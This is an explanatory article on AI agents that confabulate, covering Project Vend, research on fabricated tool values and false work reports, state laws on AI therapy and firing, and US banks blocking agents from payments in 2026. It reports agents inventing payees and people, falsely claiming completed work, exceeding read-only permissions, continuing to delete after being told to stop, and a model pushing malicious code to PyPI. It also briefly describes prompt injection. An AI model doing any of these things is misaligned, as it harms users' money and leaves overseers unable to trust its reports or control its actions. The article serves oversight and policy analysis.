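# Restricting or removing AI systems that confabulate from high-stakes tasks

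## What confabulation by an AI agent is and which limits can be set on it

Confabulation is when an AI system makes up something false and states it confidently. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this about medicine and law, about the policies of the companies that use them, and about their own work. Developers now also connect these models to tools, and a model that uses tools to send messages, change records or make payments is called an agent. An agent can act on something it made up before anyone reads it. Whoever deploys an agent can impose a scope restriction, which limits the subjects it handles, the actions it may take or the size of those actions. A stronger response is removal, which gives the task to a person or to ordinary software. Banks, developers and researchers disagree about how far to go, most visibly over payments.

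### The word

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the standard definition of confabulation. The generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. This includes output that departs from the input or contradicts something the system stated earlier in the same context. NIST regards all this as a natural result of models that predict likely words. The definition is broad enough to include a model repeating a common mistake from its training text, though people who deploy agents are mostly troubled by content that had no source at all.

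"Hallucination" is the colloquial name for confabulation, and NIST records a complaint from commenters that the word attributes human traits to software. The same complaint largely applies to "confabulation", which also comes from psychiatry. *Confabulation* (2024) still prefers it because it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and does not suggest malice. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist whatever one changes when the model answers, for instance because the model never learned the fact. It uses "semantic illusion" for cases where the model has the right information and still answers wrongly. This distinction is much more useful for repairing a model than for deciding what the model may do, because a customer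 given a wrong account number loses the same money in either case.

NIST's example of harm is a confabulated summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. In that case, the harm happens because the doctor believes the summary. An agent can act on its own confabulation without anyone reading it first. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* gives this difference as the reason agents need their own rules.

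### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs gave a language model a small shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic described the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The shopkeeper, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web for products, keep notes on balances and cash flow, talk to customers on the messaging platform Slack and change prices at the checkout. It also had an email tool for requesting restocking help and contacting wholesalers, though the tool reached no outside address.

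Many of its failures were bad business decisions rather than confabulation, such as selling metal cubes below cost and giving discount codes to customers who pressed for them. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, counts a wrong action as hallucinated only if it rests on a fabricated or misperceived context.

Claudius made errors of that narrower kind too. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius directed them to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign the contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers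 that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It also recorded in its notes a meeting with that team that never took place, about an April Fool's joke that had supposedly made it believe it was human. After that it went back to normal work.

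Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode and conceded that parts of the set-up had been somewhat deceptive towards the model. The shop is also a single case, involving a model that developers have long since replaced and customers who tried from the start to make it misbehave. The case is useful for showing the kinds of error that can occur, but it cannot show how common they are.

### Four forms

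The Venmo account was an invented detail in a real request for payment for a real sale. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, lists fabricated parameters among the recognised errors. Parameters are the values that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, so a made-up recipient or invoice number would also count. This kind of error is easy to miss because everything around it is correct.

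Claudius falsely reported that it had talked with Sarah, that it had visited Evergreen Terrace and that a security meeting had taken place. Each report also contained a false claim, such as that Sarah existed. Claudius's promise to deliver in a blazer implied that it was human, a false claim that NIST had warned a model might make.

Like chatbots, agents can state false facts, and one way they do so is by making up a value when a tool fails to return it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models look up values in fictional internal systems where every lookup returned something unusable. For example, a user might ask for an account balance, the tool would return a corrupted string, and a fabricating model would answer with an exact dollar figure. When prompted to base its answers on the tool's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash misrepresented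 the situation in 14.1% of cases. It never did so when the tool reported its own error, but it did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. These rates come from an older model under forced failures, but even an agent that can only read an account can misstate what is in it.

Some of the misleading answers in that experiment blamed a nonexistent restriction for withholding the figure. They are small examples of an invented rule or policy, the one form of confabulation that the shop did not clearly produce. The best-known case comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In April 2025 its customers were logged out when they switched devices, and a support reply signed "Sam" said this was expected under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was a bot and that there was no new policy. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. The invented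 policy had already spread through developer forums by the time Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, posted a correction on Reddit, which PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* quotes.

The most common form of confabulation by agents appears to be falsely reporting the work they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had described and classified 10.3% as false accounts of the agent's own actions and 0.8% as false references. The ratio is a rough guide, because users write only about failures that annoy them enough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false reports directly and also found them common. It asked twelve recent models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line of it,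 yet agents skipped files in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues distinguish these overclaims, which contradict the agent's own record, from hallucinations, which they treat as errors about the input or the world. NIST's wider definition covers both.

A false report can also be based on something true. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a limited test and then assured the user that a program would start normally, although the test did not include the services the program depended on. Outside programming, an agent can simply claim to have sent an email that it never sent. Anthropic's help pages have an entry on such claims, titled *Claude is producing links that don’t work*.

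### Confabulating and overstepping

An agent may also act without permission, which is a separate fault from confabulation. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of annotated agent runs, gives an example of both. An agent with a read-only account exceeds its permission by trying to edit a title. The system refuses the edit, and the agent then confabulates by reporting that the title has changed.

The attempt might still be innocent if the agent misunderstood its permissions. Overstepping them knowingly is more serious. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos 5 worked persistently to get malicious code onto PyPI, the open online library that supplies most software for the Python programming language. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model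 was on the real internet, and found its actions consistent with knowing this.

Confabulation and deliberate disobedience have different causes and need different remedies. Better information often cures confabulation. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to declare whether a lookup had succeeded before it answered, the rate of misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a model that used the wrong part of a file-storage service, got empty responses and reported success. When it was given the service's documentation, it did the task correctly. Neither remedy would stop an agent that knew the facts and disobeyed its instructions anyway. Restricting the agent's scope works against both faults, because an agent without a payment tool can't send money to a recipient it invented or to one it chose against instructions.

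Some cases are hard to classify. Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned to clean up a Gmail inbox, used up its query allowance, deleted nothing and reported that all the eligible threads were gone. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts this as deceptive behaviour. Smyth and colleagues' criterion ignores intent and compares only the report with the record. Their test is more practical for setting limits, because the owner of the inbox is left with the same uncleared mail whatever caused the false report.

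### Limits, from mild to strict

The mildest restriction limits the subjects an agent may handle. Claudius, for example, could have answered questions about stock and passed every question about payment to a person. That would have kept it from naming a Venmo account, provided that the filter recognised the question as one about payment. It would not have prevented the confabulation about Sarah, which arose during restocking, a task the agent was supposed to handle.

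Another limit restricts the agent's actions. An agent with read-only access can see information, such as a balance, but cannot change anything. A draft-only agent prepares orders or messages for someone else to send. Read-only access would have stopped Claudius from changing prices, but not from directing customers to an invented Venmo account. None of the tools that Anthropic lists let Claudius move Venmo money, and the customers moved it themselves because of what the agent told them. A draft-only rule could have prevented this only if it covered the agent's messages as well as its orders.

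A spending cap limits the damage from an error but does not make errors less likely. In the shop, it would have limited the purchase of metal cubes, which caused the steepest fall in the business's value. A cap on single purchases also needs a cap on total spending, because an agent can repeat a small mistake many times. Both caps apply only to money the agent itself spends, so they would not have covered customers' payments to the wrong account.

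An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. If every payment instruction had waited for approval, someone could have compared the account in the message with the shop's real one. But a reviewer who only checked that the message read well would have approved it, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes that lapse more likely. The gate also has to be outside the model. United Nations University argues that over a long chain of steps, an agent can lose track of instructions to ask before acting or put the immediate problem ahead of them. It cites a researcher's report that an agent handling her inbox began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop.

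Removal means taking the agent off the task. The shop could have stayed open with a printed label on the refrigerator showing the Venmo account, and Claudius could have kept searching for suppliers, which Anthropic counted among the few things it did well.

The order is only rough. A spending cap of zero comes close to read-only access, and a strict approver may restrict an agent more than a low cap does. Most of these limits also don't prevent false reports, since an agent still has to report on whatever work it does. The protection against false reports is an independent record, such as the log of opened files that Smyth and colleagues used, or the comparison that Pysklo and colleagues made of a system's data before and after each task.

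### What makes a task high-stakes

NIST measures risk by the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Someone choosing a limit can rarely estimate how likely a confabulation is in a given task, but usually knows a good deal about how much harm it would do.

A team called T54 argued that better models make failures less likely but do not eliminate them, and that a single failure in a brokerage account can cause an immediate loss (Fortune, 2026). Unless that loss can be limited, the team wrote, users sensibly keep agents to low-risk tasks.

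Reversibility can matter as much as size. A wrong price on the shop's iPad takes a moment to correct. A wire transfer cannot be undone, Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. Even a reversible error does harm if nobody notices it in time, and a false report is especially damaging because it prevents the check that would have caught the mistake. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. One of the test tasks was to decide whether to release a payments service.

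A company has more reason to choose its agent's limits carefully if it has to pay for the agent's mistakes than if it can leave customers with the loss. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reported in October 2026 that it was still unresolved who is responsible when an agent makes an unintended payment.

By these measures, Claudius ran a low-stakes shop. The sums were mostly small, and its customers worked in the same office as the people running the experiment. If a model similarly invented an account when paying a company's supplier, the loss could be large, irreversible and unnoticed until the supplier complained. The stakes depend on the task, so a model that is acceptable for one task can be dangerous for another.

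Some people would remove confabulating systems from high-stakes tasks altogether. Others would keep using the systems but limit what they may do. A third group would let the systems do these tasks and hold the company that deploys them, the developer or an insurer responsible for the errors.

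## The case for removing confabulating systems from high-stakes tasks

People who want confabulating systems removed entirely from high-stakes tasks argue that invented output reads like true output, that some losses cannot be undone, that deployers should have to show that their systems are safe, and that compliance with a flat ban is easier to check than compliance with any milder rule. Some banks already keep AI agents out of customer accounts. Several legislatures have barred AI from particular tasks, though mostly for other reasons, and a few organisations have withdrawn products that produced falsehoods.

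### The argument

A confabulation gives readers little reason to check it. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system which cannot be consistently accurate is much less useful for medical diagnosis, financial decisions and the control of critical infrastructure. Better models may not solve this, because fewer people look for errors as errors become rarer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time.

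Confabulation is a bigger problem in agents because they work in steps, and a false value at one step becomes the input to the next. If each step is right 99 times in 100 and the errors are independent, an agent will complete a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Real agents sometimes catch their own errors, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a low error rate per step can still lead to mistakes in many long tasks.

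The second premise concerns what happens after the error. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner, which would also be able to drain the account. Zou and colleagues put the general trade-off in a formula:

U = V · S − C_h − C_e

In the formula Zou and colleagues use, U is the usefulness of the whole arrangement, V is the value of a task done successfully, and S is the share of tasks that succeed. C_h is the cost of the people involved, and C_e is the cost of errors, including damage to reputation and to society. The right amount of human involvement is the amount that maximizes U. Zou and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, but it implies removal when the cost of errors far outweighs everything else. Suppose an agent saves a company $2 of clerical time on each supplier payment, and a payment to an invented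 account permanently loses $50,000. The agent is worth using only if it makes that mistake less than once in 25,000 payments.

Few companies could show that their agent is that reliable. To be 95% confident of it from testing alone, a company would need about 75,000 realistic test payments without such an error, and it would have to start again if the developer made a material change to the model. Defenders of removal think the agent should stay off the task until somebody has done this work, because otherwise it is being tested with the money of people who could lose it. Mitchell and colleagues reason similarly, finding no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents and many foreseeable harms. Zou and colleagues add that existing law does not hold an agent accountable, and that it is hard to say whether the developer or the deployer should answer for its mistakes. This uncertainty about liability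 is a further reason to require proof of reliability before the agent is used.

California nearly wrote this burden of proof into law for a different danger. KPBS's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2025) reports that a bill, AB 1064, would have kept chatbots away from children unless companies showed that the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026).

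The remaining premise is practical. An auditor can check in minutes whether an agent has the credentials to make a payment. Checking whether its error rate is below one in 25,000, or whether staff really read what they approved, takes far longer and leaves more room for dispute. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that operations that seem safe individually can be harmful in combination, and that an agent might find a way around a guardrail. An agent without access to payments has far fewer operations to combine.

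### Why its sources stop short of removal

Neither paper proposes outright removal. Mitchell and colleagues object to *fully* autonomous agents, meaning systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. An agent that chooses among payment tools supplied by a developer is one level below full autonomy on their scale, so their ban would not cover it. Zou and colleagues want people and agents to work in teams, with people taking over when the stakes are high. They concede that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves.

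These papers justify removal only if a person checking the agent's work would miss too many of its errors. The first premise gives this some support, but a historical example from Mitchell and colleagues is evidence against it. They write that in 1980 computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and that people exposed the false alarm by comparing different warning systems. Those people had independent evidence to check against. Removal is most persuasive where a reviewer would have only the agent's own account.

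### Laws that take the task away

Legislators have gone furthest in restricting AI in therapy. Nevada's governor signed AB 406 on 5 June 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), it took effect on 1 July. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits offering people in the state an AI system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. It also bars providers from claiming that a system can give such care. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $15,000. Licensed clinicians may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, but not in providing care directly to a patient.

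Illinois followed on 1 August 2025, when its bill became a public act (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI communicate with clients therapeutically, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may still draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

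False output was not the stated reason for either law. The Illinois Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Representative Hernandez, who supported the Act, compared the problem to a patient getting a diagnosis from someone pretending to have medical training, or from "some chatbot imitating a real doctor". In *AI regulation in Nevada*, NASW-NV, the social workers' association that campaigned for Nevada's law, complained of platforms offering therapy without credentials, oversight or accountability. The Nevada law does address accuracy by requiring clinicians to independently check anything an AI system produces when it handles billing or organises session notes.

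A chatbot that never said anything false would still have no licence, so the Illinois and Nevada laws would still apply to it. The laws show that a legislature can bar AI from a task in a few pages, but they are poor evidence that legislators did so because of confabulation.

More states acted in 2026. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont, like Illinois, now require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional. Rhode Island also bars therapists, with limited exceptions, from using AI to determine treatment plans. Colorado and Tennessee forbid companies from presenting AI as a therapist but do not ban the chatbots, and Colorado will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. Utah permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

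California's legislature also passed a therapy bill, SB 903, which Newsom vetoed on 30 September 2026. Its backers came closer than anyone in Nevada or Illinois to naming false output as a reason. *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a statement on EIN Presswire, listed clinicians' worries about chatbot therapists, including incorrect treatment recommendations, privacy and over-reliance.

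### Laws that forbid sole reliance

Other laws let AI take part in a decision but require a person to make it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions about paying for care. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, which a licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide. The law deliberately leaves insurers free to approve care automatically. National Law Review lists similar laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska, and two bills pending in Congress.

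SB 1120 also requires the tool to consider the patient's own medical history and not rely only on data about groups. This rule addresses wrong decisions about individuals. An algorithm can make such decisions without inventing anything, so confabulation is at most a small part of the reason for this rule.

Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", the same day he vetoed SB 903. The act covers firing and discipline from 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it. The penalty is $500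 per violation, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

Error was a stated reason for California's law. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said AI systems had been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", and that his office pointed to people fired by mistake. However, the law covers much more than confabulation. It applies to any software that turns data into a score, classification or recommendation, including attendance trackers that cannot generate text.

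Newsom signed similar laws in the same weeks. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes AB 1979, which bars health providers, starting in January 2027, from using AI to independently perform any clinical function reserved for licensed professionals. The firm presents the law as protecting clinicians' independent judgment and does not mention false output as a motive. ITPro also mentions a law that stops lawyers from handing core work entirely to AI.

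A rule against sole reliance on AI, such as SB 947, is less clear than a ban. The statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review expects that courts will have to settle what it means. An employer could say that the software was one factor among several, and an inspector would then have to reconstruct how a manager decided. Nevada's ban on AI delivering therapy is simpler to enforce because an inspector can open the product and see what it does.

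### Products withdrawn after false statements

Companies and public bodies have also removed systems over false output without being legally required to. In December 2024 an iPhone feature that summarised news alerts produced a false headline under the BBC's name. According to the headline, Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, and Reporters Without Borders called on the company to withdraw the feature. In January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps but not for other apps. It restored the news and entertainment summaries later that year in iOS 26 for users who chose to turn them on, with a warning that summarising could change a headline's meaning.

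Google acted faster when the person harmed was a US senator. In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn wrote to the company that its Gemma model had invented a rape accusation against her and supplied links that did not support it. Within days, at the start of November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Google said it had never meant Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions. Developers could still use the model through its programming interface.

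New York City was far slower to act on its MyCity chatbot, which launched in 2023 to advise business owners about city rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot wrongly stated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online with stronger disclaimers. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would end it, and gave its cost as a reason.

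The speed of removal in these cases depended more on who complained than on how much harm the error could cause. MyCity's advice could have led a landlord to break the law, yet the chatbot stayed available for almost two years after its errors became public. Supporters of removal can fairly cite this as a reason to set the rule before deployment, when no one yet has a product to defend. Apple's decision is a useful precedent for narrow, temporary removal. But Apple brought the summaries back with a warning and a choice for the user, which does not show that they had become accurate. All three products only produced text, so none of these cases tests the premise about irreversible actions.

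### What a category rule gets wrong

A ban on a category of task will cover some harmless uses, and Newsom has vetoed two bills on this ground. In his veto letter for SB 7, the 2025 version of the No Robo Bosses Act, he wrote that the bill would have placed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He objected to SB 903 because its definitions would have covered legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace therapy, and because it would have required clinicians to approve routine screening results directly.

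After the first veto, the legislature narrowed the bill. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that SB 7 would have applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and to contractors as well as employees. SB 947 covers only the discipline and firing of employees. The narrower scope made the bill acceptable to Newsom, but it also means an employer may still let software reject a job applicant without the review that the new law requires for a dismissal.

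Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* makes the stronger complaint that the state may be denying residents a new, safe and effective treatment. How much this matters depends on what care a patient would otherwise get. The backers of SB 903 themselves said that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, so for some people the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait or no care.

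A ban can also miss harmful uses. Nevada's ban covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide care, which seems to leave out a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses as a therapist. This omission is large, since the same statement in support of SB 903 cites a Harvard Business Review report that therapy and companionship are among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so a company may be able to avoid the ban by relabelling its product. Nevada's rule on false credentials covers only claims that the provider makes or knowingly programs a system to make, so if a chatbot made up a counselling licence by itself, the provider could argue that it had not known.

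This objection is the hardest for defenders of removal to answer, because confabulation is a fault of the system and can also occur in tasks the bans don't cover. Illinois lets therapists use AI to process billing and insurance claims as administrative support. If the AI invents a charge, the Act's only protection is that the professional remains fully responsible. Nevada is more careful and requires an accuracy check on billing. Defenders of removal can reply that a rule that stops some harm is still worth having, but they must then concede that a short list of banned tasks is not enough.

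Finally, a ban may stop being justified a few years after a legislature passes it. If Zou and colleagues are right that the best amount of human involvement falls as AI improves, a fixed ban will eventually exclude systems that do the job better than the people who replaced them.

### End dates, exemptions and re-admission

Legislators can address some of these objections in the law itself. An end date forces them to reconsider the law, an exemption allows uses they consider harmless, and a re-admission clause lets a system back in once someone has shown that it works. Most of the laws contain only exemptions.

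| Measure | Exemptions | End date | Re-admission on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | Administrative support, self-help materials, peer support, religious counselling | None | None |
| Nevada AB 406 | Administrative tasks, self-help products | None | Partial, in schools only |
| California SB 1120 | Approvals of care | None known | None known |
| California AB 1979 | Administrative functions | None known | None known |
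| California SB 947 | Union agreements that waive it, some aircraft and defence work | None known | None known |
| California SB 903 (vetoed) | Administrative and supplementary support | None known | Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration |
| California SB 867 (chatbot toys) | None known | Four years | None known |

SB 867, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys with chatbots for children under 16, has the only end date in the table. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) presents it as a child-safety measure rather than a response to confabulation, but its four-year limit would also suit a ban based on confabulation well. Models can change a great deal in four years, and people who want to keep the ban after that have to argue for it again.

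Nevada bars public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental health work, but counsellors may use AI under a policy that the state education department must write. The policy must include a way to examine the system's accuracy and efficacy. The law makes no such exception outside schools, so it would forbid a company to offer a therapy chatbot in Nevada even if federal regulators cleared it.

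SB 903 had the better design. It would have barred AI from direct psychotherapeutic communication unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the system, which puts the burden of proof on the company and gives it a way to meet that burden. This approach depends on having a competent examiner. The FDA fills that role for medical devices, but a company that wanted to prove its agent fit to pay suppliers would have no obvious equivalent to apply to. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, has said he will reintroduce it in the session that opens on 7 December 2026, and Newsom has invited a narrower version.

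## Keeping agents out of payments while letting them read accounts

In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse, a personal assistant that books travel, sends emails and advises users on their finances. By the end of October, without waiting for legislation, the US banks JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab had all said that outside agents could not move their customers' money. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let agents read balances through approved connections, and Schwab is building one. How much this protects a customer from confabulation depends on how the agent would have gained access to the money.

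### How an agent reaches the money

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to let it log in with the customer's password and fill in the payment form on the bank's website. National Law Review (2026) points out that the bank then cannot tell the agent from the customer, and that the agent has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. If the agent invents a payee or an amount, it can enter that straight into the form. The only safeguards are those the bank designed for people, such as a daily transfer limit or a request to approve the payment on the customer's phone. The phone request is the better protection because it shows the payee and the amount to the customer, who knows what she asked for. It fails if she has also given the agent her security codes. Banks have warned customers not to do this, according to Black Enterprise's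 *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

An agent that reads accounts through a permissioned data connection has no access to the payment form, so it cannot enter an invented payee. A company such as Plaid, which links bank accounts to apps, holds the customer's authorisation and passes on balances and transactions. The agent can still misstate what it has read, as did the models that Sethi and colleagues tested with failed lookups. A customer who is told she has $2,400 when she has $1,900 may then make a payment that her balance doesn't cover.

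A connection can also let an assistant take a limited set of actions. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) describes how the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. The assistants can analyse a portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades if the user approves each one, but they cannot make payments or withdraw money. An assistant might still misstate a fund's fees and lead the user to approve a poor trade. The user would then own the wrong fund, but the money would not have gone to a stranger.

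The last route is a card credential tied to a mandate, the recorded instruction that sets what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. The agent receives a token in place of the real card number, and the card network or the issuing bank declines any charge that breaks the token's conditions. This blocks charges above the limit and nearly all invented payees, since a payee must be a merchant that accepts cards and that the mandate allows. Invented product details usually get through, because an ordinary card charge includes the merchant's name and the total but not the items bought.

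### What each institution did

JPMorgan spoke first, on its 13 October earnings call, where chief executive Jamie Dimon said that letting in just any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson told Hong that the bank turns away any outside agent it detects trying to get in with a customer's credentials. The table's sources are National Law Review for JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup; The Paypers (2026) for Bank of America; International Business Times' *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* for Morgan Stanley; and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* for PNC.

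| Institution | Date in 2026 | What it blocks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Outside agents that log in as the customer, send money or pay bills | Reading balances through Plaid or a similar provider |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Limits agents' access to deposits until it has liability rules | Reading balances through authorised connections |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Unauthorised agents, including Muse | A planned connection for balances and research |
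| Citigroup | 16 October | Outside agents that log in or transact on its digital platforms | Limited reading through certain providers |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October | Outside agents on its platforms | No public statement |
| PNC | November | No announced block; new terms make the customer responsible | No public statement |

Press counts of the banks that "blocked" agents vary because the banks' measures vary. National Law Review at one point includes Wells Fargo among the banks that refuse agents' logins, but Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is less restrictive. It says that from 24 November the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and it reserves the right to block certain tools. Bank of America's position is also softer than a ban, since it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

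Schwab's planned connection will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Schwab will make the connection read-only through the permissions it grants, because the standard does not do this. The limit will therefore hold even if the connected model makes an error about what it is allowed to do.

Few customers seem to be affected so far. Schwab has millions of accounts, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, International Business Times reports. He gets a daily report of them and said "it's not many", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. These figures include only detected agents. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot agents using a customer's login,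 but if National Law Review is right that such an agent is indistinguishable from its owner, the low counts may partly reflect poor detection.

On 22 October Axios reported that banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts. Some had apparently gone beyond their instructions, and a few had contacted bank call centres. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* adds that no confirmed report shows a customer losing money this way. The banks acted on the risk before there was public evidence of loss, which puts the burden of proof on those who want agents to have access, as defenders of removal favour.

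### The reasons the banks gave

The banks' arguments are mostly about fraud and security. National Law Review lists thieves stealing credentials from the company that runs the agent, bots posing as legitimate agents, and fraud rings using agents to multiply purchases and refunds. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Because criminals were running those agents, a ban on agents that customers choose would not have stopped the break-ins. Such a ban does keep customers' passwords off agent developers' servers, where criminals could steal them in bulk.

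Prompt injection is a separate danger. Someone hides text in a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows it as though its user had written it. The result can look just like a confabulated payment, with money going to an account the customer never chose, and the same check of the payee would catch both. Injection is probably worse for the customer, because a thief supplies a working account number, while a number the model made up may belong to nobody, so the payment would fail.

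Bank of America restricts agents mainly because of liability. The Paypers reports that the bank's restriction will last while it develops protocols for who pays when an AI-authorised payment goes wrong, and that the bank is working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law on authorisation may need clarifying. Several banks have rewritten their terms to make customers responsible for an agent's errors. Wurster said Schwab blocks agents because it wants control over authentication and the customer's experience.

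Error comes up least often. In a speech to the Economic Club of Chicago, Dimon said that customers who let agents pay for them assume the agents will act properly on their behalf, "and they may not", as quoted in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). That concern would cover an agent that invented a payee, but it would equally cover one that a thief had taken over. Ally Bank came closest to naming confabulation. In a November email, it warned customers that AI services could misunderstand instructions, take unintended actions or "generate inaccurate information", according to Black Enterprise, which cited a Business Insider report. Ally did not announce a block in that email.

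Confabulation is therefore a very small part of the banks' reasons for keeping agents out of payments. Even with an agent that never made anything up, the banks would still face stolen passwords, planted instructions and unsettled liability, so they would have nearly as much reason to keep it out.

JPMorgan's plans for its own agents also suggest that it does not think confabulation rules out automated transfers. The bank uses agents internally and intends to put them in customer-facing apps. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that it has also begun a pilot of Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest. JPMorgan could fairly answer that it can test and limit a tool it built, and that Smart Cash may rest on ordinary forecasting software, which does not tend to invent payees.

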